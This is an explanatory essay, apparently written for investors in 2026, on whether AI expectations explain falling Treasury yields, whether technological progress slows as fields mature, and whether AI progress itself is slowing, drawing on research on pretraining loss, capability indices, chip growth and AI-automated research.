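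**Safer government debt.** A more optimistic explanation is that AI makes the US government better able to pay its debts. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that tax revenue rises with economic growth while most government spending barely responds. Using official budget estimates, they calculate that when slower growth costs the government a dollar of revenue, its spending falls by only about eight cents. Faster growth therefore leaves much more money for bondholders. They estimate that raising growth by one percentage point increases the value of government debt by 108 per cent, while lowering it by one point reduces that value by 87 per cent.

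Those figures look high compared with the same article's smaller scenarios. An extra half point of growth adds $6.5 trillion (about 20 per cent) to the debt's $32.1 trillion value if interest rates rise along with growth, and $13.3 trillion (about 41 per cent) if they don't. An extra tenth of a point adds $1.3 trillion, which would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points.

On that last estimate, the explanation requires only small changes in belief. Lustig, Kung and Paron found that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around releases, and an increase of about 0.013 points in expected growth would be enough to cause this. Thirty such increases would total about 0.4 points, which is far more plausible than a fall of 1.47 points. Bondholders would still have to trust Congress not to give away the extra revenue, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

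Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs that investors thought a US default less likely, but found no strong pattern in the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, reports that Treasury yields also rise on news of larger deficits without any systematic change in the price of this insurance. Investors may worry about inflation or demand more compensation for holding long-term bonds without expecting the government to miss a payment.

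The estimates of r* are a better test because they leave out the extra yield that investors demand for risk. In Christensen and Rudebusch's three-day windows, the real yield for the period five to ten years ahead fell by about 0.63 percentage points in total, though this fall was not statistically significant. The estimates of r* fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points, between a third and just over half of that. If their models correctly separate r* from the extra yield for risk, safer debt could explain much of the rest of the fall in the real yield, but not the fall in r*.

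**More saving by the rich.** Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models an economy in which AI takes over some of the work and more income goes to the owners of capital. These owners value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share as they get richer. The long-run real interest rate is

R = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their wish to hold it. If ρ is 4 per cent and θW rises from 0.5 to 1, the rate falls from about 2.7 to 2 per cent. Workers' wages also rise, even though workers receive a smaller share of total income, so lower rates in this model don't mean that ordinary people expect to be poorer.

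The economy reaches this richer state only if investors are too optimistic for long enough to build a lot of capital. If they lose confidence early, it slides back. In the July 2026 version of the model, the investment boom also raises interest rates at first, because companies compete for funds, and rates fall only later. Good news should therefore raise shorter-term yields and lower very distant ones. But Andrews and Farboodi found that real yields fell at every maturity around the 17 good-news releases, and fell most for the shortest bonds. Caballero's mechanism may matter in the long run, but it is a poor explanation for what happened within weeks of a release.

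In Maresca's 2026 model, described in the previous section, the safe interest rate falls because the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. The newsletter publisher Blockworks identifies these buyers as workers without access to risky investments, who respond to the threat of automation by saving much more. The equity risk premium rises from 6 to over 20 per cent, according to the abstract reproduced on Marginal Revolution.

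This explanation fits the direction of the yield changes and doesn't require investors to expect a weaker economy. It fits their size less well, since the model predicts only a small fall in yields at all maturities. Higher precautionary saving should also appear in household data, but Christensen and Rudebusch found no support for it in saving rates.

Björkegren's finding that yields fall after closed models are released and rise after open ones, if it holds up, favours explanations based on who receives the gains. The two kinds of model use similar technology, but the owner of a closed model keeps more of the profit, while an open model lets other companies build on it. Those companies may also borrow to do so, which would raise yields without any change in workers' fears. Releases since December 2025 fall outside all the samples described here, so researchers can use them to test whether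 the pattern continues.

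## Whether technological progress slows as fields mature

Share and bond prices give some idea of what investors expect, but they can't show whether those expectations are reasonable. Judging that requires evidence on how technologies have developed in the past.

People who argue about whether progress is slowing often mix up three questions: whether a particular technology stops improving, whether each researcher achieves less than before, and whether the whole economy grows more slowly. The answers can differ. Between 1971 and 2014, computer chip density rose by about 35 per cent a year, while the growth each researcher achieved fell by more than 90 per cent and US total factor productivity (TFP) grew by less than 1 per cent a year.

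### Why some technologies stop improving

The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at a little under 600 miles an hour, and today's airliners fly at about the same speed. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying much faster takes far more fuel. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only Air France and British Airways bought it.

Other technologies improved for decades. The price of solar panels fell by more than 99 per cent between 1976 and 2019, and the price of lithium-ion batteries by about 97 per cent between 1991 and 2018. Both prices fell by about 12 per cent a year on average.

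Whether a technology has stalled often depends on the measure. New airliner models in 2014 were no faster than those of 1968, but they burned about 45 per cent less fuel per passenger. Chip makers largely stopped raising clock speeds in about 2005 because faster chips overheated, but they kept fitting more transistors onto each chip. A conventional silicon solar cell can turn at most about 29 per cent of sunlight into electricity, and the best laboratory cells already exceed 27 per cent, so further price falls will have to come mostly from cheaper manufacturing. An investor judging whether a technology is slowing therefore has to decide which improvements customers will pay for.

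### S-curves and why the bend is hard to date

Engineers often describe the life of a technology with an S-curve, in which performance rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off near a ceiling. In the simplest version,

growth rate = r × (1 − P ÷ K)

where P is performance, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the very beginning. At 10 per cent of its ceiling, a technology still grows at 90 per cent of its original rate. Halfway up, it grows at half that rate.

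The table follows three imaginary technologies that start at 1 and at first improve by about 35 per cent a year:

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 12 | 27 | 35 | 37 |
| 16 | 55 | 108 | 122 |
| 20 | 80 | 288 | 403 |

In year 8, the low-ceiling technology is only about three months behind the high-ceiling one. A delayed product or a new way of testing performance could easily hide a gap that small. Twelve years later, the high-ceiling technology is 3.6 times as good as the low-ceiling one.

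The slowdown is also easy to miss because absolute yearly gains are largest halfway up the curve. The low-ceiling technology gains most around year 15, when its percentage growth has already halved. People may therefore be most impressed by a technology just before its yearly gains start to shrink.

A field can keep growing after individual technologies level off if better ones replace them. Computers ran on vacuum tubes, then on separate transistors, then on integrated circuits. If a new technology arrives every 15 years with a performance limit ten times as high as the last one's, the field grows by about 17 per cent a year on average. If each new technology instead raises the limit by the same amount, percentage growth slows. A field that goes from 100 to 200, 300 and 400 at 15-year intervals grows by 4.7 per cent a year at first, then 2.7 per cent, then 1.9 per cent.

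The next technology may also take longer to arrive. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts US "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. These surged with the personal computer and the internet, then dropped sharply, and had only begun to recover when the data ended in 2011. Researchers sometimes fill the gap by recombining what they already have. The paper cites a study of the drug industry, where chemists discover new molecular building blocks less often but make up for it by combining known ones.

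### More researchers for the same growth

A technology can improve at a steady rate and still become harder to improve, if the industry keeps hiring more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this using an identity:

growth = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives an effective number of researchers. Research productivity is growth divided by that number. Keeping up Moore's Law, under which chip density doubles about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Since density grew no faster, research productivity had fallen to about an eighteenth of its old level, a decline of roughly 7 per cent a year.

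If research productivity falls by 5 per cent a year, it halves in about 14 years, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. Research effort then has to rise by about 5 per cent a year (1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.053) to keep growth constant, so it has to double in about the same time.

Research productivity has fallen in many fields, but those fields have progressed at very different rates. Chip density grew by 35 per cent a year, or about 400,000-fold in all, while research effort rose 18-fold. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, US crop yields grew by 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, or about 1.8-fold in all, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Knowing only that ideas in a field are getting harder to find is therefore not enough to tell whether the field resembles chips or crops. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work and related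 studies, and finds that improvements take more and more research in very different fields.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Philippon (2022) repeats this criticism of the chip example in *Additive Growth*. A 35 per cent improvement adds 350 transistors to a chip with 1,000, and 350 million to a chip with a billion. Measured in transistors, each researcher now adds far more than in 1971.

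Neither percentage growth nor a count of transistors is the right measure of progress for every purpose. Percentage growth is the better guide if users benefit about equally from each doubling. People's productivity has risen far less than their computing power, as Charles Jones pointed out, so a count of transistors greatly overstates the benefit.

### Are companies running out of ideas?

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk gives the example of a seed company that develops better varieties every year, but its customers don't know about them or think they are too risky to plant. Yields would stagnate even though the research was going well.

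Fort and her co-authors therefore measured separately how many patents companies got from their research and how closely patents correlated with sales growth. To do this, they matched patents to US Census records of all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021.

Research spending roughly tripled after inflation, and patents per dollar rose by about half. A company that raised its research spending by 10 per cent got about 2.5 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6 per cent more by the 2010s. The link between patents and growth also strengthened. When a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. But the growth that companies shared regardless of their patents, size or age declined steadily after the early 1990s.

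Fort and colleagues suspect that companies now benefit less from one another's ideas, though they didn't test this. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* lists two other possible causes, slower labour force growth and the political influence of large companies. Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works at this think tank. Asterisk cites evidence that less productive companies have gained market share from more productive ones.

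The results are less encouraging for stock-market investors than the headline finding. Publicly traded companies produced fewer patents per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start, although they produced more breakthroughs per dollar. According to Asterisk, a 2025 version of the study also found that the stock-market value of the average patent had fallen. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) found that research in US manufacturing earns much higher returns than it did in 1976, but that it also becomes obsolete faster and technological rivalry has risen sharply. Companies may therefore be inventing as well as ever but keeping each advantage for less time.

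### Do patents measure ideas?

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because companies keep some inventions secret and the legal standard for a patent changes. In the 1990s, for example, US courts made software easier to patent, which could have raised the number of patents per dollar without any rise in ideas. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less valuable, their link with growth should have weakened, and it didn't. This eases the concern somewhat, but companies that are already growing may also file more patents, so the link doesn't prove that the patents cause the growth.

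Other researchers who analyze patent text are more pessimistic. In RMIT's *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress*, Edward Podolski, a finance professor at the Australian university, describes a computer analysis of more than 11 million US patents from 1969 to 2024. The total number of patents grew exponentially, but the number that were radically new or introduced ideas others later adopted has been flat since the early 2000s. Research spending rose over that time, so there were fewer breakthroughs per dollar.

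The same analysis also shows that such counts are a poor guide to performance. Podolski's index of transformative inventions in neural networks peaked between 2015 and 2018, then returned to its earlier level, but ChatGPT and all its successors came after the peak. Perhaps the crucial ideas came first and companies then spent years exploiting them, or perhaps AI laboratories stopped patenting their best work. Either way, an investor who sold when the index fell would have missed the boom.

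Bloom's and Fort's teams disagree partly because they measure research productivity in different units. Suppose 100 researchers add 20 ideas a year to a stock of 1,000, which is growth of 2 per cent. Once the stock reaches 2,000, the same growth rate takes 40 new ideas a year. If each researcher still finds one idea every five years, the field now needs 200 researchers. Fort's method, which counts ideas per researcher, would show no decline in research productivity, while Bloom's, which measures percentage growth per researcher, would show that it had halved. Both could be right, and an investor who needs constant percentage growth should worry about Bloom's number. The difference in units doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Fort and colleagues also found that the total stock of US patents grew at a rising percentage rate.

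### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents were becoming less "disruptive", meaning less likely to make earlier work obsolete. They scored each paper by looking at later papers that cite it or the works in its reference list:

score = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

A paper's score is (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the paper, three cite both and one cites only the references, the score is (6 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.3. Between 1945 and 2010, average scores fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field of science.

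A paper with no references gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R must both be zero. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that such papers and patents produced the trend, and that database errors often affect them. When papers and patents with no references are excluded, the decline disappears for papers and shrinks for patents.

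*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding with regressions that account separately for works with no references. Papers' scores still decline, but the decline looks very small. By 1969, the average paper scored only about 0.013 lower than in 1945, while having no references raised a paper's score by 0.69. Longer reference lists could also lower scores, because a later paper is then more likely to cite both a work and its sources.

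Even if inventions became much less likely to make earlier work obsolete, that would mean little for share prices. A chip that builds on last year's design can still earn its maker billions.

### The US economy since 1890

The economist Robert Gordon made the best-known case for a slowdown in the whole economy in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). His estimates of US TFP growth are:

| Period | TFP growth per year |
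|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.5% |
| 1920–1970 | 1.9% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% |

Gordon argues that many of the great inventions could happen only once. Electric light, running water, the car and antibiotics changed almost every part of daily life, whereas computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work. He thinks most of the productivity gains from computers and the internet had come by 2004. That date fits RMIT's figures, in which output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2005 and 1.4 per cent a year from 2005 to 2025.

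US income per person grew by about 2 per cent a year over the long run despite these swings in TFP, partly because people spent longer in school and more women took paid jobs. Gordon doubts that Americans can repeat those gains. He forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2 per cent a year from 2015 to 2040, and output per person by only 0.8 per cent as the population aged.

His argument explains the past better than it predicts the future. The table also shows growth rising from 0.5 to 1.9 per cent after 1920, decades after inventors had developed electric light and the combustion engine. An economist who extrapolated from the years before 1920 would have failed to predict the fastest half-century in the record.

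### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Philippon thinks economists see a slowdown because they expect total factor productivity (TFP) to grow by a constant percentage each year, when it actually grows by a constant amount. If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year, which was growth of 2.45 per cent at first. Forty years later, TFP had nearly doubled, so the same yearly increase was growth of only about 1.2 per cent.

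To test this, Philippon fitted both patterns to US data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast TFP through 2019. The constant-amount forecast stayed close to actual TFP, while the constant-percentage forecast was much too high. From 1890 to 2019, constant amounts gave better ten-year forecasts in all 23 countries he studied.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) ran a stricter test. (Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) They began with a 90 per cent probability that growth occurs in constant percentages rather than constant amounts, and updated it with each year's data. Until about 1960, the data barely favoured either pattern. By 2022, when the sample ends, nearly all the probability had moved to constant amounts. Professional forecasters' ten-year predictions also fitted constant amounts better.

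The statistical dispute reflects a disagreement about whether today's inventions make all later research more productive. Philippon asks what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. If productivity grows by a constant percentage, every later discovery would have built on a higher base, and US output per hour would now be twice as high. If it grows by a constant amount, output per hour would be about 15 per cent higher. Philippon finds the doubling implausible. Drugs discovered with the help of a better microscope, for example, don't help anyone build an even better microscope.

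Growth by constant amounts doesn't fit all of history, however. The yearly increase in US TFP roughly tripled around 1930, as factories and homes widely adopted electricity. British data suggest earlier jumps in the second half of the seventeenth century and around 1830. A theory that allows for occasional jumps can fit almost any history, and three jumps in under 400 years are too few to predict when the next one will come. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that no one could have predicted the change in the 1930s from either pattern.

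### What each view implies for 2050

The table shows what these views imply for US output per hour. In the long run, output per hour grows about 1.5 times as fast as TFP, because companies also add capital as they become more productive. The rows based on Bloom and colleagues start with TFP growing by 1.2 per cent a year and research productivity falling by 5 per cent a year. Philippon gives 1.2 per cent as the average TFP growth for the 40 years to 2020. The rows also rest on the assumption that discoveries themselves make further discoveries harder, so research productivity falls more slowly when growth slows.

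| View | Growth in output per hour in 2050 | Total rise, 2026–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth, or Bloom with effort rising 5% a year | 1.8% | 54% |
| Bloom, effort rising 2% a year | 1.1% | 40% |
| Bloom, constant effort | 0.8% | 33% |
| Gordon, extended from 2040 to 2050 | 1.2% | 33% |
| Philippon, no new jump | 1.1% | 32% |

Gordon and Philippon disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, but their forecasts for 2050 are almost the same. Fort's results don't imply a particular growth rate. If ideas are plentiful and something else is holding companies back, growth could return to the 2.1 per cent of 1990–2005 once that obstacle is gone, and output per hour would rise 65 per cent by 2050.

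None of these views implies growth near 30 per cent a year, or even 5 per cent. An investor who expects such growth has to believe that AI will break the historical pattern. Philippon puts the chance of a new jump at 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, or 11 to 21 per cent by 2050, based on how rarely jumps have happened. Someone who thinks AI resembles electricity would choose a much higher figure. But even if a jump in 2030 were as large relative to existing TFP as the one in the 1930s, output per hour would be growing at only about 3 per cent a year in 2050. Faster growth would probably require research effort to rise far more quickly than the number of human researchers can, for example because AI does the research.

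### How far an investor can extrapolate

A trend that has lasted for decades is a fair guide to the next few years, provided the measure isn't close to a known limit. Suppose an investor in year 8 of the S-curve example owns the technology with a ceiling of 100 and assumes it will keep improving by 35 per cent a year. After four years, the forecast is about 23 per cent too high. After twelve, it is more than four times the actual level. This matters for shares because about three quarters of the value of the S&P 500 comes from payouts more than ten years away, where the trend is least reliable.

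Investors should also check whether revenue is rising as fast as the cost of progress. If a company spends 20 per cent of its revenue on research, and has to raise that spending by 7 per cent a year while revenue grows by 4 per cent, research will take 27 per cent of revenue after ten years and 35 per cent after twenty. The technology would improve at the expected pace while research used up a growing share of the profit.

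Investors also shouldn't assume that fast growth in one technology will extend to the whole economy, or that a field's next technology will belong to the companies that lead it now. Makers of vacuum tubes didn't automatically profit from integrated circuits, even though computers kept improving.

Share prices might not fall much if economic growth slowed, because interest rates tend to fall with growth. In the earlier example, the price of the S&P 500 implied payout growth of 4.5 per cent a year at a 7 per cent discount rate. If expected growth fell by 0.7 percentage points, roughly the gap between the top row of the table and Philippon's, with the discount rate unchanged, the index would lose 22 per cent. If the discount rate fell by half as much as growth, in line with the historical link between growth forecasts and real interest rates, the loss would be 12 per cent.

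## Whether progress in AI itself is slowing

AI could supply the extra research effort that much faster economic growth would need, but only if AI itself keeps improving.

To judge whether AI progress is slowing, an investor should look separately at outputs (how good the models are) and inputs (such as chips, money and researchers' time). In late 2026, the supply of chips is growing more slowly than it was in 2023, but the best models are improving at least as fast as before.

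### How well models predict text

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well it has learned to do this. The developer gives the model text it hasn't seen, notes the probability it assigned to each token that came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the method with a short sentence.

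Suppose a model gives the correct token probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 per cent on three successive predictions. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is their average, 1.03, compared with zero for a perfect predictor.

Companies used to keep these figures secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives the company's figures since 2022, measured on its own computer code. Taiwan's *Liberty Times* (自由時報, 2026) listed the main ones. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave the correct token, e^(−loss).

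| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% |

Most of the improvement in pretraining loss since GPT-4 is very recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. These rates come from two straight lines that the evaluator METR fitted to the data. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, because under them each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by less than the one before.

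Pachocki says OpenAI's models became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics once their loss fell below 0.8, and began to solve important open problems at about 0.76. He expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he can't say which. Reaching that range from 0.732 would take OpenAI 2.5 to 4 months at the 2026 rate, or about 1.5 to 2.5 years at the earlier rate.

The sevenfold figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from only 13 models, all from one company. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the sudden change: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and computing power at once. Pachocki similarly credits the 2026 gains mainly to long-running research and more computing power.

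The measurements may also be flawed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which could hide some progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger than it was. The change in tokens wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 itself.

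### What the models can do

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend at all on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts tasks such as coding or science problems, and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general test of capability as 127 and 149.

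Those scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the best score had risen by 14 points a year from the first reasoning models, it would have reached about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly six months ahead of the trend.

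One score is weak evidence of a new acceleration, but nothing in the index looks like a slowdown. The year's results in mathematics don't look like one either. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the model solved the ten problems with about $2,000 worth of computing.

Another common yardstick is the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.5 months for recent models, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

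Epoch AI checked four measures of AI progress for acceleration and found none in one of them, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't aimed much reinforcement learning at tasks like that. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly where developers train models hardest, which matters to investors who expect AI to take over work that is difficult to score.

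OpenAI's loss is falling seven times faster, yet the capability index remains close to its old trend, and the reason is unclear. One hypothesis from METR researchers, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. The gap may also arise partly because pretraining is only one source of progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models and finds that, among models with equal loss, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best open models overall. If the same holds for OpenAI, about half of its progress comes from outside pretraining. Investors should give the capability index more weight than loss because it is closer to what customers pay for.

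### The "wall" of 2024

Forecasts of a slowdown were common in late 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled.

OpenAI's own figures now support the claim that progress in pretraining was slowing. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5. But over roughly the same period, the best score on Epoch's index rose from 126 to 155, mostly because of reasoning models. These models took over as gains from pretraining flattened, much as integrated circuits took over from separate transistors.

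Then pretraining started working again. OpenAI's had stalled for reasons that seem specific to the company, and the forecasters had mistaken its problem for a limit of the technology.

### Why slower chip growth hasn't slowed AI

The table gives recent estimates of how fast the inputs are growing. Algorithmic efficiency improves when a developer needs less computing to get the same result. If it improves sixfold in a year, a model that took 600 chips to train would take 100 the next year.

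| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | about 6-fold | 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | 2.6-fold | year to mid-2026 |
| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | year to mid-2026 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 6-fold | estimated in late 2025 |

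The sales figures come from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and the next two rows come from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated algorithmic efficiency in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Chip growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart and colleagues note that the evidence isn't statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

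Growth of 2.5-fold a year is a slowdown only compared with 2023. The industry still sells more than six times as much computing power each quarter as it did two years earlier. Gains from chips and algorithms also multiply. If computing power from chips grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, developers can do 15 times as much as the year before, and algorithms account for about two thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

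Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the technology frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more than nine times that number. But such estimates can be badly wrong, and Kaplan says that outsiders have usually overestimated the figures for Claude.

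This arithmetic explains why progress continued but not why it would speed up. If algorithms also improved sixfold in 2023, chips and algorithms together grew 36-fold that year. To match that with today's chip growth, algorithms would have to improve more than 14-fold a year. Either they are now improving much faster than the estimate from late 2025, or companies are getting more from chips in ways that the total doesn't capture. OpenAI, for example, could use idle or scattered chips for one large training run, but only until the spare chips run out.

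### What happens when AI does the research

The previous section described growth as research productivity multiplied by research effort. The standard equation for the production of ideas adds an assumption about how productivity falls as a technology advances:

growth rate of A = c × E ÷ A^β

A is the level of the technology, here the amount of useful work AI can do on a given set of chips. E is research effort, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

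E rises only as fast as companies can hire when people do the research. If AI does it, E rises with A, because AI researchers that are twice as efficient can do twice as much research on the same chips. Growth then depends on A ÷ A^β, so it speeds up if β is less than 1 and slows down if β is more than 1.

According to the equation, doubling all the research ever done multiplies A by 2^(1/β). Progress accelerates if that factor is more than 2, because the technology then adds more research capacity than it took to develop, and slows if the factor is less than 2. The table shows both cases over five doublings of A, assuming that AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

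| Doubling of A | Twice the research gives 2.5 times the technology (β = 0.76) | Twice the research gives 1.5 times the technology (β = 1.71) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 months | 20 months |
| Third | 9 months | 32 months |
| Fourth | 7 months | 52 months |
| Fifth | 6 months | 86 months |
| All five | 3.7 years | 16.8 years |

In the accelerating case, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in about six and a half years. That is impossible, so something outside the equation would have to stop the acceleration, probably a shortage of chips or of time to run experiments.

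The fading case is less bleak if the number of chips grows, as it does in practice. If chips grow 2.5-fold a year and AI research effort grows with them, growth in A eventually settles at about 3.6-fold a year. If chips grow only 1.5-fold a year, it settles at about 1.8-fold. An investor who thinks ideas are getting harder to find should therefore watch the chip supply closely, since its growth eventually determines how fast algorithms improve too.

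### Signs that the loop has started

Anthropic (2026) estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. It measures who led the work, not how much faster the research went. If the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

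Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, thinks the effect is already larger. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he estimates that the speed-up from AI labour is roughly twofold. The two figures are compatible if AI also helps people with the research they lead themselves.

The most common objection is that researchers need not only ideas but also computing power to run experiments. Suppose a project takes ten weeks of thinking and coding and ten weeks of experiments. If AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the experiments would still take ten weeks, so the project could go at most twice as fast. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the strictest version of this objection, which predicts almost no benefit from extra labour unless computing power also grows faster. He still finds it plausible that experiments will become the bottleneck later.

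AI may loosen that bottleneck by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, which has eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. For research of this kind, better judgement has the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips. However, eight tasks are a small sample, and a company's researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on.

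Some improvements may appear only in very large training runs, so AI researchers couldn't discover them with small experiments. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson concludes that this does slow the loop, but probably only slightly. His argument relies partly on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether the guess is right.

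The faster progress of 2026 is weak evidence for the loop. Pachocki attributes only a small part of OpenAI's gains to automation, although he thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that each company's rate of improvement rose once, roughly doubling at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic may have sped up later simply because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

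METR also drew a graph that includes Anthropic's unreleased models and shows capability rising by 29 points a year on a related index. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That would leave room for a modest feedback effect. Davidson concludes that the feedback loop may or may not fade. Even if it does, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

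### The case for a slowdown

Much of the recent progress may have come from gains that companies can make only once. If a developer raises the share of its training budget that goes to reinforcement learning from 1 to 50 per cent, the computing power behind that method rises 50-fold even if the budget stays the same. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. OpenAI made a similar one-time gain from two years of delayed pretraining research. Once companies have used up such gains, progress depends on new ideas and new chips, and chips are already growing less than half as fast as in 2023.

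Keeping computing power growing at even its present rate of 2.5-fold a year will be expensive. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, which is not a pessimistic assumption, spending has to rise by almost 80 per cent a year. The largest cloud companies are investing roughly $800 billion in 2026, and at that growth rate the total would pass $14 trillion in 2031, nearly half of the current output of the United States. So unless chips become cheaper much faster, growth in computing power has to slow within a few years.

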